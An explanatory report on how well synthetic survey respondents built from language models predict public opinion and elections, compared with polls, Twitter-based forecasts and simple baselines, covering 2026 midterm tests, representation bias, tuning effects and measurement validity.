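Leakage raises a model's scores, so it is a reason to doubt good scores but not bad ones. If a model does poorly on questions whose answers it may have read, there is no reason to expect it to do better on new ones.

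A model that can search the web has another shortcut, because it can read the polls it is supposed to compete with. Wheeler (2026), in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, tested this informally in October 2026. When he told ten chatbots to consult polls and betting markets, all ten correctly predicted that the Democrats would win the Senate. Without the polls, six of the ten predicted that the Republicans would keep it. This is thin evidence from one blogger, but it suggests that much of the forecast came from the polls, a weakness the Irish and Dutch Twitter studies shared.

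### The 2026 Senate test

The American midterms of 3 November 2026 let researchers test a current model on results that did not exist when it answered. The polling firm Verasight ran such a test on 14 competitive Senate races and reported it in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns. They describe it as one of the first public out-of-sample tests of this technology, and possibly the first.

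They started from a table that divides the population into 21 million cells, each a combination of traits and a place. They adjusted it to match the 2024 election results and Pew Research Center's 2026 figures on how many people identify with each party, then drew 1,000 personas for each state. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day, which is fair because later polls would have reflected more information.

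The errors below are in the two-party margin, the gap between the Democrat's and the Republican's share of their combined vote.

| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error in the Republicans' favour | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| RMSE with that average error removed | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners picked | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

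The skill of the synthetic respondents against the polls is 1 − 8.3/6.4, or about −0.30. (Some fields calculate skill from squared errors, which would make it −0.68.) The third row follows from the first two, because the square of the RMSE is the square of the average error plus the variance around it. It shows that a shared lean towards the Republicans accounts for much of the shortfall, since the skill would be about −0.17 without it.

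The lean may come partly from matching the personas to the 2024 electorate, because the country then moved a long way towards the Democrats. Compared with a CNN voter poll, the synthetic respondents mostly had the direction of the differences between groups of voters right but made them too small. The errors were largest among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose votes are hard to guess from party or past behaviour.

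Fourteen races also provide much less evidence than fourteen independent tests would, because one national swing can push every forecast off in the same direction. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, examined the final polls of five organisations in six close Senate races. Every poll that missed by more than 5 points understated the Democrat. If the errors in any two of *n* races have a correlation of ρ, the races provide as much information about the average error as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones would. With 14 races and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. The difference of one winner is therefore not meaningful on its own, and even the difference in RMSE could reverse in another year.

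Both forecasts were scored against preliminary returns from 5 November. Later counts could change both errors, but the errors would change together, so the comparison is more reliable than either error alone.

The test also covered only one pipeline. Cummins found that another model or prompt can give quite different answers, so a different silicon sample might still have beaten the polls. The personas already contained the 2024 results and current polling on party identification, so the test didn't isolate the language model's own contribution to predicting voters. A forecaster could have used the 2024 results alone, and a synthetic poll is worth paying for only if it beats that forecast too.

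Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it gains if synthetic respondents look bad. In a separate post, it advertises that national polls using its data came within about 2 points of the House vote, while polling averages missed by more than 4. However, the synthetic forecasts used a leading model and a publicly documented method, and they were fixed before the vote. This left less room for a convenient result than in any of the early Twitter papers.

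### The 2026 House study

Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, built much more elaborate personas for the House elections. Each had an invented biography and memories of important events, and some also saw news. The model reasoned in several stages before answering whether the persona would vote and for whom. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each kind of person would vote, and weighted these estimates by the number of such people in each district.

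In one week's wave, the Democrats led by 18.7 points nationally, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The richer personas were more Democratic than those built from demographics alone. The researchers called this a move in the correct direction because polls also showed Democrats ahead, but they warned of a persistent leftward bias and said they had not conclusively established predictive accuracy.

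The synthetic estimate looks better when compared with the election result instead of the polls. Ten days after the vote, Morris (2026) wrote in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that the Democrats were on track to win by about 14 points. The synthetic estimate was therefore about 5 points too high and the polling average about 5 points too low, so half of the 10-point gap between them was the polls' error. Polls are a good baseline, but they can't replace the election result as the measure of a forecast's accuracy.

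A tie on one national number doesn't show that the method works. In the two 2026 tests, Verasight's synthetic voters were too Republican by 5.7 points and these were too Democratic by almost 5. The tests covered different contests, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, someone who had commissioned both before the election could not have known which way to correct either one.

### A benchmark for individual answers

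Election results test forecasts of vote totals, but many users of synthetic respondents want to know how particular people would answer, which needs a different baseline. Gayo-Avello tried to predict individual votes on Twitter, using people who announced their votes on election day in 2008, and reports that counting their earlier tweets about each candidate did worse than assigning their votes at random.

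The most careful comparison for language models is *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, July 2026). It gave four models the demographic traits of real survey respondents and asked for each person's answers to ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and sixteen from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

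Their main baseline is a lookup table built from half of the human respondents. It predicts the most common answer among people with the same traits, and uses a broader group when too few people share those traits. They also fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting categories. They scored all predictions on people from the other half.

| Share of individual answers predicted correctly | American attitudes | World values |
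|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Best language model | 58.9% | 27.7% |
| Worst language model | 49.6% | 17.0% |

On American attitudes, the best model only tied with the lookup table, and the logistic regression beat both with 62.2%. On world values, even the best model was 11 points behind the table, a skill of −0.18. Part of that deficit comes from harsh scoring, because many of these questions have a ten-point scale and a near miss counts as wrong. When the researchers measured distance instead, the best model was off by an average of 1.83 scale points and the baseline by 1.74, so the model was still worse, but only by about 5%.

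The models reproduced overall distributions of answers much better, especially when the researchers asked for the probability of each answer rather than a single choice. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means completely different ones, most of the usable results from that prompt were below 0.05. But the models exaggerated differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' actual confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers.

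The surveys were public, so their data may have leaked into the models' training data. That might have made the overall distributions look more accurate, but it can't explain the poor individual predictions. The four models are well behind the best models of late 2026, but the larger ones exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smaller ones, and Sonnet predicted individuals no better than the lookup table did.

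The baseline had a large advantage because it drew on thousands of human answers to the same questions. Where a good survey already exists, the comparison decisively favors the lookup table, which is cheaper and at least as accurate. But nobody can build such a table for questions that pollsters have not asked, and synthetic respondents would be most useful for those questions. The benchmark does not show whether a model would answer them better than an informed guess.

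## Who is represented, and why more data does not fix it

More data help only if they come from people who represent the population being studied. Thousands of survey answers made Chen and colleagues' lookup table hard to beat, but hundreds of thousands of tweets did little to help election forecasters. Tumasjan and colleagues had about a hundred times as many tweets as a typical poll has respondents. Sample sizes like this made Twitter data look strong, and they are part of the appeal of synthetic respondents, since a researcher can generate a million of them.

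### Coverage, self-selection and volume on Twitter

A tweet count can misrepresent the electorate in three ways. Some voters have no account, which is a coverage problem. Of those who have one, only some post about the election, which is self-selection. And those who post do so in unequal volume, which gives some of them hundreds of times the influence of others.

Twitter users represented the electorate poorly from the start. Gayo-Avello reports that only 11% of Americans used Twitter at the time of the first studies, and he cites a 2009 survey that called these users "overwhelmingly young". Only two of the studies in his meta-analysis had used location data to exclude people who couldn't vote in the election, although he accepts that language partly filtered them out when the tweets were in German or Dutch.

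Self-selection and volume are easier to see in later data. For *National Politics on Twitter* (2019), Pew Research Center followed American adults with public accounts for a year. Only about 39% of them posted about national politics at all, and 10% of all the users wrote 97% of the political tweets, so a count of mentions would mostly measure that 10%. Fake accounts can distort the volume further. Metaxas and colleagues warned that propagandists create them in bulk to amplify a message, and none of the studies Gayo-Avello reviewed had tried to filter them out.

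### Correcting for age

A forecaster who knows that Twitter users are younger than the electorate can give the older users more weight. Gayo-Avello tried this in a study that used the sentiment of tweets to estimate vote shares in several states in the 2008 presidential election. Twitter profiles had no field for age, so he matched users' full names and counties with public records. He found the ages of about 2,500 people, most of them between 18 and 44, and weighted their tweets by each age group's turnout in 2004.

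Weighting by age reduced the MAE from 13.10 points to 11.61. He considered this a significant improvement, but the error was still about twice that of repeating the previous election's result. Some of the remaining error came from misread tweets, which age weighting cannot fix. Weighting also corrects the sample less than it seems to, because it uses the 60-year-olds on Twitter to represent all 60-year-olds. In 2008, 60-year-olds who tweeted about politics were unusual for their age.

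Corrections can even increase the error. In the Dutch Senate study of 2011, plain tweet counts had a mean absolute error of 0.89 points by Gayo-Avello's calculation. Normalising the counts raised it to 1.33, and adding sentiment scores and a correction for users' political leanings raised it to 2.0. This is only one election, but nobody could have known beforehand that the plain counts would be the most accurate.

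### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how much a large but unrepresentative data set is worth in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018). For any data set drawn from a population,

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion, which measures how much people's opinions differ. The correlation ρ measures how strongly, across the whole population, a person's opinion is related to whether that person is in the data. If the people in the data have the same average opinion as everyone else, ρ and the error are both zero.

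To prove this, let *R* be 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else, and let *Y* be a person's opinion.

1. The average opinion in the data is the population mean of *R* × *Y*, divided by *f*.
2. Subtracting the population's average opinion leaves the covariance of *R* and *Y*, divided by *f*.
3. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and dividing this by *f* gives the square root in the formula.

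Nothing in the proof depends on how people got into the data, so the formula applies to polls and to Twitter alike.

Meng's example is a data set with 1% of American voters, about 2.3 million people, and a correlation of 0.005. He estimated a correlation of about this size from a large survey on support for Donald Trump in 2016. In a close race σ is about 0.5, so the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people has a typical error of 0.5/√400, which is also 2.5 points. The data on 2.3 million voters is therefore about as accurate as a random sample of 400, although the usual formula would give it a margin of error of less than 0.1 points.

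In Meng's example, a correlation of 0.005 means that 1.05% of one candidate's voters are in the data and 0.95% of the other's. No one would notice such a gap, and nothing about volunteering keeps it that small. Random selection, by contrast, typically produces a correlation of about 0.00007 in a population of 230 million. Self-selection can also be far worse than in this example. The *Literary Digest*'s 19.6-point error in 1936 is about what one would expect from a random sample of six people.

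The same algebra extends to tweet counts, assuming for simplicity that every tweet expresses its author's opinion. Replace *R* with *W*, the number of tweets each person writes, which is zero for most of the population. The error becomes

error = (correlation of *W* with opinion) × (standard deviation of *W* ÷ mean of *W*) × σ

This formula combines coverage, self-selection and unequal volume. It also shows why collecting more tweets doesn't reduce the error. If a researcher collects for twice as long and everyone keeps posting at the same rate, the standard deviation and the mean of *W* both double, so the error stays the same.

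### What more personas can fix

A silicon sample has no obvious *f*, because its personas are not members of the population who happened to answer, and generating more of them doesn't bring in anyone new. Its error instead has two parts: the difference between the true figure and the average answer the model would give over infinitely many personas, and simulation noise, which is the chance variation from using a limited number.

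A larger sample reduces the noise but leaves the bias unchanged. Suppose a model's average answer is 6 points too high on a question that splits people evenly. With 500 personas, the noise is about 2.2 points and the RMSE is 6.4. The RMSE falls to 6.04 with 5,000 personas and 6.00 with half a million. Real results look similar. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that 5,000 personas did no better than 500.

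Low noise can be mistaken for accuracy. CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break describes a German team that repeated a survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves. The team generated 21 synthetic data sets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and collected three human samples for comparison. Over time, the synthetic samples came to match one another surprisingly well, but they did not match the human samples as well. A company that runs a synthetic panel twice and gets similar results would therefore learn only that the noise is low.

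A shared prompt also gives every persona the same error. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that reordering the facts about each respondent, without changing their content or wording, could shift overall estimates of public opinion by 10 points or more. Using ten times as many personas with the facts in the same order would not reduce that shift.

More data can also mean more detail about people, which can help a synthetic sample if the data describe the right population. Lee and Perelli (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, built personas from anonymised records of public behaviour and used them to simulate the answers of demographic groups. Personas from sources unrelated to the survey rarely beat basic demographics, largely because those sources covered different people from the survey. Results improved substantially when the researchers accurately matched personas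 to the groups they were simulating. Personas built from past answers to the same kind of survey also improved as the question history grew.

### Training text and preference tuning

For a language model, the closest equivalent of *f* is the share of people whose words are in its training text. Twitter's three problems recur there: some people write nothing online, those who write choose their subjects, and a few write enormous amounts. But Meng's identity doesn't apply exactly, because a model doesn't average its text. It can draw on what others have written about a group as well as on what the group's members wrote, which may help or may reproduce a stereotype. Outsiders also can't measure who wrote the text. A pollster can publish a response rate, but many of the biases in AI systems are hidden from public view, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to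 some surveys*.

Kennedy and colleagues found that language models were substantially less accurate for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Some people had hoped that the models would be most useful for simulating such groups, which pollsters struggle to reach. The drop in accuracy is what one would expect if a model was trained on little text from these people and has to combine what it learned about Black voters with what it learned about Republicans.

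Developers then use preference tuning to train the model further, towards the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. This makes it more helpful but can also change the opinions in its output. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, measured this on nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center's panel, they compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

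Their measure accounts for how far apart two answers are. To compute it, they find the least movement along the answer scale that would turn the model's distribution into the group's, divide it by the largest possible movement, and subtract the result from 1. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always chooses the next answer, "a fair amount", scores 0.67, and one that always chooses "not at all" scores 0.

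The table compares an early OpenAI model without preference tuning, davinci, with a later tuned one, text-davinci-003. Neither had a persona.

| Match with Americans who are | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

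The untuned model matched conservatives and liberals about equally well. The tuned model matched every group less well, and its match fell about twice as much for very conservative people as for liberals. The two models may have differed in more than their tuning, but Santurkar and colleagues found that tuned models generally shifted towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. The tuned model also tended to give only a group's dominant view, with more than 99% approval for President Joe Biden in one case. Every model, tuned or not, represented people over 65, Mormons and widowed people poorly.

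Telling a model which group to represent helped only modestly and solved none of these problems. A researcher also could not correct for liberal bias by subtracting a fixed amount, because the bias varied by topic. For example, two of the more liberal models gave conservative answers on religion.

These models date from 2022 or earlier, so the results are not a guide to the models of late 2026. Newer tests are needed to determine whether the pattern has lasted.

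### Errors by group in recent models

In a test Pew Research Center published in September 2026, digital twins estimated the public mood poorly overall and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal, according to the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026).

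Before the midterms, Pew's president, Michael Dimock, wrote in *The Hill* that synthetic surveys "are not reliable substitutes for public opinion" (quoted in Bessette Pitney Text, *Why Polling Is Difficult This year*, 2026). Pew runs a large human panel, so it is not a neutral judge. But the weakness with Republicans fits what Santurkar and colleagues found for conservatives three years earlier, with other models and much less detailed personas.

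Verasight had also found large errors for Black respondents. For *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris compared 1,500 real responses with 1,500 synthetic ones in 2025 and found an average error of about 8 points for the main demographic groups. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes errors of up to 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump, and 30 points for one smaller group.

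The human survey figures used to judge a model contain error too. A sample of 1,500 Americans might include about 180 Black respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points before weighting, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap between the model and the survey. For a group with only ten people in the sample, the margin is 31 points, so a 30-point gap may be weak evidence about the model.

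*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) provides broader evidence. The study tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health and crime to education and values. It compared the models' answers for each group with a baseline that gives every group the survey's average answer. The baseline ignores group differences, but it was still more accurate than the models. The models' skill score was therefore below zero on the task for which people use personas.

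This baseline is harder to beat than it sounds. If 48% of one group and 52% of another agree with a statement, an average of 50% misses each by only 2 points. The average also comes from the survey itself, so it matches the overall result automatically. A model could get the gap between the groups exactly right and still do worse than the average because both of its estimates were 5 points too high. But errors in the overall level can't be the only problem, because Ratto also found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most.

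Synthetic responses were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Policies are often meant to help these groups, so a government agency that used a synthetic survey to plan a service would get its worst estimates for many of the people who need it.

### Stereotyped or flattened

Models sometimes exaggerate group differences, as Smith and Chen and colleagues found. But *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models made groups look more alike than they are. They preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. A researcher therefore can't correct the results by shrinking every gap by some fraction.

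Ratto found both errors, depending on the topic. Some of the details contradict *Necessary for What?*, because in Ratto's data the models erased group differences in access to services and other parts of people's lived experience. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Ratto also reports that models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. Without human answers for comparison, a researcher can't tell whether to shrink or widen a gap between groups.

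### Weighting the personas

Defenders of silicon sampling can reply that none of this is a sampling problem. A researcher can draw personas from a census, include people who never go online, and let each persona answer once. The personas' recorded traits then match the population's, and no persona counts more by saying more. Gayo-Avello had to search public records to learn the ages of 2,500 Twitter users, whereas a silicon sampler sets each persona's age in the prompt.

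Weighting can correct the mix of people among synthetic respondents, which is an advantage over Twitter. But it corrects only P(traits) in the silicon-sampling formula, so any error in how the model answers for a given kind of person remains.

Weighting can even increase the total error. Suppose 20% of a population rarely write online, and 60% of them support a policy. Support among everyone else is 50%, which the model estimates correctly, so true support is 52%. In an unweighted sample, the people who rarely write online would make up only 5%.

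| Model's estimate for people who rarely write online | Total before weighting | Total after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50.25% (1.75 points too low) | 51% (1 point too low) |
| 45% | 49.75% (2.25 points too low) | 49% (3 points too low) |

Weighting helps in the first row because the model gets the direction of the difference right. In the second row the direction is wrong, and weighting gives the mistake four times the influence. The groups that need the most extra weight may well be the ones a model has learned least about.

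Tests with real models support this. Verasight weighted its human and synthetic samples identically in the 2025 study, and the average error still ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model. Researchers at the survey platform Prolific compared results with and without personas, using answers from 996 Americans as the benchmark. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that demographic personas tripled the error in the distribution of answers compared with asking the model for the overall figures. Prolific has a commercial interest in this result because it sells access to human respondents, and a model asked for overall figures may be recalling published polls. Still, the result is a problem for the defence, because weighting depends on the personas.

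Human polls have the same weakness in principle. If the few young men who answer a poll differ from those who don't, giving their answers more weight won't reveal the difference. But random recruitment limits how much the two groups can differ at the start, and the answers come from actual young men, so a change in their opinions may appear in the data.

A human poll also gives some warning when there is little data on a group. A pollster who finds 12 Black Republicans in a sample has a margin of error of about 28 points for them and will normally refuse to publish a figure. A silicon sampler can generate 10,000 synthetic Black Republicans and calculate a margin of 1 point, although the extra responses add no information about real ones.

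## What tweets and model answers measure, and how it changes over time

A representative sample is useful only if its answers measure what the researcher wants to know. In an ordinary poll, people answer the pollster's question. Nobody asked Twitter users how they would vote, and synthetic respondents do not vote, so researchers who use tweets or model answers have to show that these data measure opinion.

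A measure has construct validity if it captures what its users say it measures. Researchers test this in two ways. Convergent validity means the measure agrees with established measures of the same thing, as when tweet counts match votes. Discriminant validity means it is distinguishable from measures of other things. Jungherr and colleagues found that nearly every study presenting tweets as a measure of political support had tested only convergent validity.

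Agreement is not enough, because a measure can correlate with opinion for a while without measuring it. Suppose that mentions of a party depend on how much attention it gets, and have no link to its support except through attention. Then

correlation(mentions, support) = correlation(mentions, attention) × correlation(attention, support)

If mentions correlate with attention at 0.9, and attention correlates with support at 0.8 because popular parties get most of the attention, then mentions correlate with support at 0.72 and counting tweets seems to work. In another election, the parties people talk about most may be in trouble. If attention then correlates with support at −0.5, mentions correlate with support at −0.45, even though people tweet for the same reasons as before.

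### Attention and support in Germany in 2013

A scandal is the simplest example of attention without support, since it makes people talk about a party and may also lose it votes. Jungherr and colleagues argued from this that mentions should be a poor guide to votes, then tested the claim on the German federal election of 22 September 2013. They counted the tweets posted over 12 weeks about eight parties: the six in parliament, the Pirates and the AfD, a new party critical of the euro.

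| Forecast of the 2013 vote | MAE |
|---|---|
| Opinion polls | just over 1 point |
| Result of the 2009 election (without the AfD, which was new) | 3.6 points |
| Share of mentions by name | 7.4 points |
| Share of mentions in hashtags | 9.7 points |
| Share of positive mentions, detected in three ways | 13 to 17 points |

Counting only positive tweets made the forecast error larger, though it should have made it smaller if tweets expressed support. German users could mark a tweet as favorable by adding a plus sign to a party's hashtag, and the AfD and the Pirates together received 78% of these tags but only 7% of the vote.

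The best example in the campaign data is the FDP's defeat in Bavaria on 15 September, when it unexpectedly failed to get into the state parliament. Its mentions rose sharply and stayed high for the last week of the campaign, while people speculated that it would fail nationally too, which it did. The FDP had 17% of the mentions by name over the 12 weeks but won 4.8% of the national vote.

Hashtag mentions and polls also changed differently over time. The Greens lost about 4.5 points in the polls over the period, while their share of hashtag mentions rose by almost 3 points. Across the parties, the correlation between hashtag mentions and same-day polls ranged from −0.29 to 0.32.

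This is strong evidence that mentions did not measure support. The evidence that mentions measured attention is weaker, because the researchers matched peaks in the data to events such as the televised debate but did not compare mentions with a separate measure of attention. They also studied only one, rather uneventful campaign in a country where few people used Twitter, and they accept that mentions might do better elsewhere.

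Twitter responded that old German data had no bearing on the American presidential race, according to the World Economic Forum's *How to predict an election. Clue* (2016). A spokesman cited a report that Twitter chatter had favored the winners of the Iowa caucuses, whom the article names as Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. But Trump lost the Republican caucus to Ted Cruz. If the chatter favored Trump there, this is another case of a candidate getting more attention than votes.

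### The word "jobs"

The scoring method was a more plausible measure of opinion because it used what people wrote. *From Tweets to Polls* (O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues, 2010) used a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009 and compared polls with the ratio of positive to negative tweets containing a given word. The ratio was averaged over about two weeks to smooth out daily jumps.

| Tweets | Poll | Correlation |
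|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of "jobs" | Gallup's economic confidence index | 0.73 |
| Sentiment of "job" | Gallup's economic confidence index | 0.10 |
| Sentiment of "economy" | Gallup's economic confidence index | 0.07 |
| Sentiment of "obama" | Obama's job approval, 2009 | 0.73 |
| Sentiment of "obama" | Support for Obama, 2008 election | −0.08 |
| Number of "obama" tweets | Support for Obama, 2008 election | 0.79 |
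| Number of "mccain" tweets | Support for Obama, 2008 election | 0.74 |

Several of these figures should have raised doubts about what the tweets measured. It is hard to see why tweets containing "jobs" would track people's confidence in the economy when those containing "job" or "economy" do not. Tweets about John McCain, Obama's opponent, also became more common as support for Obama rose. O'Connor and colleagues suggested that people simply tweeted both names more when there was more election news, most of which was good for Obama.

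They also tested whether "jobs" tweets could forecast Gallup's index 30 days ahead. Forecasts from the tweets had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual index, but forecasts from the index's own past values did slightly better, at 0.80. Using both gave 0.81, so the tweets added almost nothing to the forecasts from past polls.

Later researchers extended the series, and at first the link seemed to hold. Until 2011, the sentiment of "jobs" tweets had a correlation of 0.84 with one survey question about the national economy, but after that the correlation became small and negative. In *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues investigated why the link had weakened and whether better methods could restore it.

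They first reproduced the original result. O'Connor and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.64 with the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment, and they got 0.65 with a different collection of tweets. Then they calculated it separately for each year:

| 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 (to June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.66 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.41 |

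These figures fluctuate from the start, whereas they would have declined if the link had weakened as Twitter changed. Conrad and colleagues concluded that the original correlation was probably a coincidence.

Two other checks support them. The first used a different formula for the score. The original divided the number of positive tweets by the number of negative ones. Subtracting the negative tweets from the positive ones and dividing by all tweets is just as reasonable, but it lowers the correlation from 0.65 to 0.00. The second check sorted the tweets by content. The correlation with consumer sentiment was only 0.17 for tweets about news and politics and −0.23 for tweets about people's own jobs. It was highest, at 0.71, for job advertisements. These might reflect the state of the economy, but their correlation fell to −0.24 with the other formula.

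Coincidences like this are easy to get with data over time. Averaging two years of data over 30-day periods leaves only about 24 separate periods, and in 2008 and 2009 the economy had one long slide and one recovery. Anything else that fell and then rose at about the same times will correlate with consumer confidence. Conrad and colleagues therefore also counted how often the two series moved in the same direction from one day to the next, and found that they did 47% of the time, about what chance would give. This check is weak, though, because the Michigan survey interviews only about 500 people a month, or 17 a day, and such small samples would hide a real daily link.

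Other researchers have used placebo tests, which repeat an analysis with tweets that should be unrelated to the subject. In *A Critical Evaluation of Tracking Public Opinion with Social Media* (2021), Ferg, Conrad and Gagnon-Bartsch used this method to test the relationship between tweets containing "Trump" and his approval rating, and found it weaker than it would seem without the test.

*Public Opinion Polling with Twitter* (2016), however, reports a strong positive correlation between Obama's quarterly approval rating and the happiness of the words in tweets that mention him. His approval was highest in his first quarter in office and lowest in the summer of 2014, when these tweets mentioned war and terrorism more often. The link may be real, but any two series that decline over a presidency will correlate, and words about war may reflect the news rather than users' opinions of Obama.

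### Google Flu Trends and drift

A measure that works can stop working if its relationship to its target changes over time, which is called drift. The best-known case is Google Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google built it to predict the reports of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. In February 2013, the journal *Nature* reported that its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Lazer, a political scientist who studied the failure, wrote that the estimate was 130% too high at that winter's peak and that the estimates had been far too high for three years.

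Lazer and colleagues blamed "big data hubris" (the assumption that a huge data set can replace ordinary data collection) and "algorithm dynamics" (changes in the search engine and in how people used it). Twitter was also changing quickly. Its volume of messages grew fiftyfold in the two years that O'Connor and colleagues studied.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) also argues that regular recalibration against the CDC's figures could have prevented most of the errors. That was possible only because the CDC kept collecting those figures. If Google Flu Trends had replaced the official reports, as some people hoped tweets would replace polls, nobody would have known that it was wrong.

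A model's training text stops at some date, so synthetic respondents built on it keep giving the same answers while public opinion changes. Switching to a newer model updates the information but also changes how opinion is measured. If a company tracks opinion every month with synthetic respondents and switches models in June, it cannot tell whether a jump in that month's results came from the public or from the switch.

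### What a model's answer is evidence of

Suppose a language model estimates that 60% of some group approve of a policy. The figure could come from a poll in the training text, which would be training-data leakage. It could come from a stereotype about what such people think. Or it could mostly reflect which words tend to follow a prompt in that format, with little connection to the group or the policy. A single answer may mix all three, and any of them can give the right number. But they fail in different circumstances, so it matters which one contributes most.

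In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested how much a question's layout affects models' answers. They asked 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, and recorded the probability of each answer letter. They then repeated the questions with the answers in different orders.

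All the models favored certain letters or positions regardless of content, and many strongly preferred "A". If a hypothetical model always gave "A" a probability of 70% and was asked for a person's sex, it would produce a population that was 70% male when "male" was listed first and 70% female when "female" was. Averaging over both orders gives 50%, which is about right only because the true share is near one half. If the question were whether the person had given birth in the past year, the same averaging would imply that half the population had.

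The real models without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) behaved much like this. Once the researchers averaged over answer orders, these models gave every option about the same probability, whatever the question. Tuned models varied more from question to question. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but even its answers were nearer to the census figures than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

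This also complicates the evidence on whose opinions models reflect. A model that spreads its answers evenly will seem to agree most with groups whose own answers are evenly spread. Santurkar and colleagues found that models represent people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these groups gave the least even answers of any age group or marital status. The poor match may therefore reflect how united these groups are more than what the models learned about them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also suggest that answer order could partly explain the apparent shift towards liberal and educated people after tuning.

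The models are old, however, and the main tests used no personas, so a synthetic respondent with a detailed description might do much better. Researchers can also easily randomise the order of answers, which removes the preference for "A" but doesn't add any knowledge of the group.

### New questions as a test of memory

If models mainly repeat polls from their training data, they should do well on questions that pollsters ask often and badly on new ones. We can test this with the digital-twin experiments that Morris and colleagues published in June 2026. The researchers drew 1,000 people from census records and used statistical models, fitted to about 15,000 real respondents, to give each person a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote and other traits. GPT-5.4 then estimated the probability of every answer to 16 questions, and the researchers compared the totals with the real respondents' answers.

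The MAE is hard to compare between questions with different numbers of options. Multiplying it by the number of options and halving the result gives the share of synthetic respondents who would have to change their answer to match the real totals. The result is halved because each change corrects two options. The table shows this share for half of the questions.

| Question | Options | MAE | Share who would have to change |
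|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 points | 3% |
| Approval of Trump | 3 | 2.1 points | 3% |
| Whether military operations in Iran are a good use of money | 3 | 4.6 points | 7% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 points | 13% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 points | 14% |
| Federal budget trade-off | 4 | 11.0 points | 22% |
| Voting for a new party's candidate | 5 | 10.1 points | 25% |
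| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 points | 32% |

The top and bottom of the table fit the memory explanation. Polls on Trump's approval appear constantly, while the strike in Venezuela took place after GPT-5.4's training. The questions in between fit it less well. Statehood for Washington is an old question, yet the model did worse on it than on the recent operations in Iran.

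Party loyalty explains more. Morris and colleagues report that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in approval of Trump and in how people intend to vote for Congress. Opinions about a war that Trump started probably follow party lines too. Interest in a new party and how much somebody has heard about Venezuela don't follow party lines.

The two best results also relied heavily on human data. The 15,000 respondents supplied the benchmark, the synthetic sample's political traits and the totals used to weight that sample. A regression on party, ideology and past vote might have estimated approval of Trump just as well as the language model did, but the researchers do not report one.

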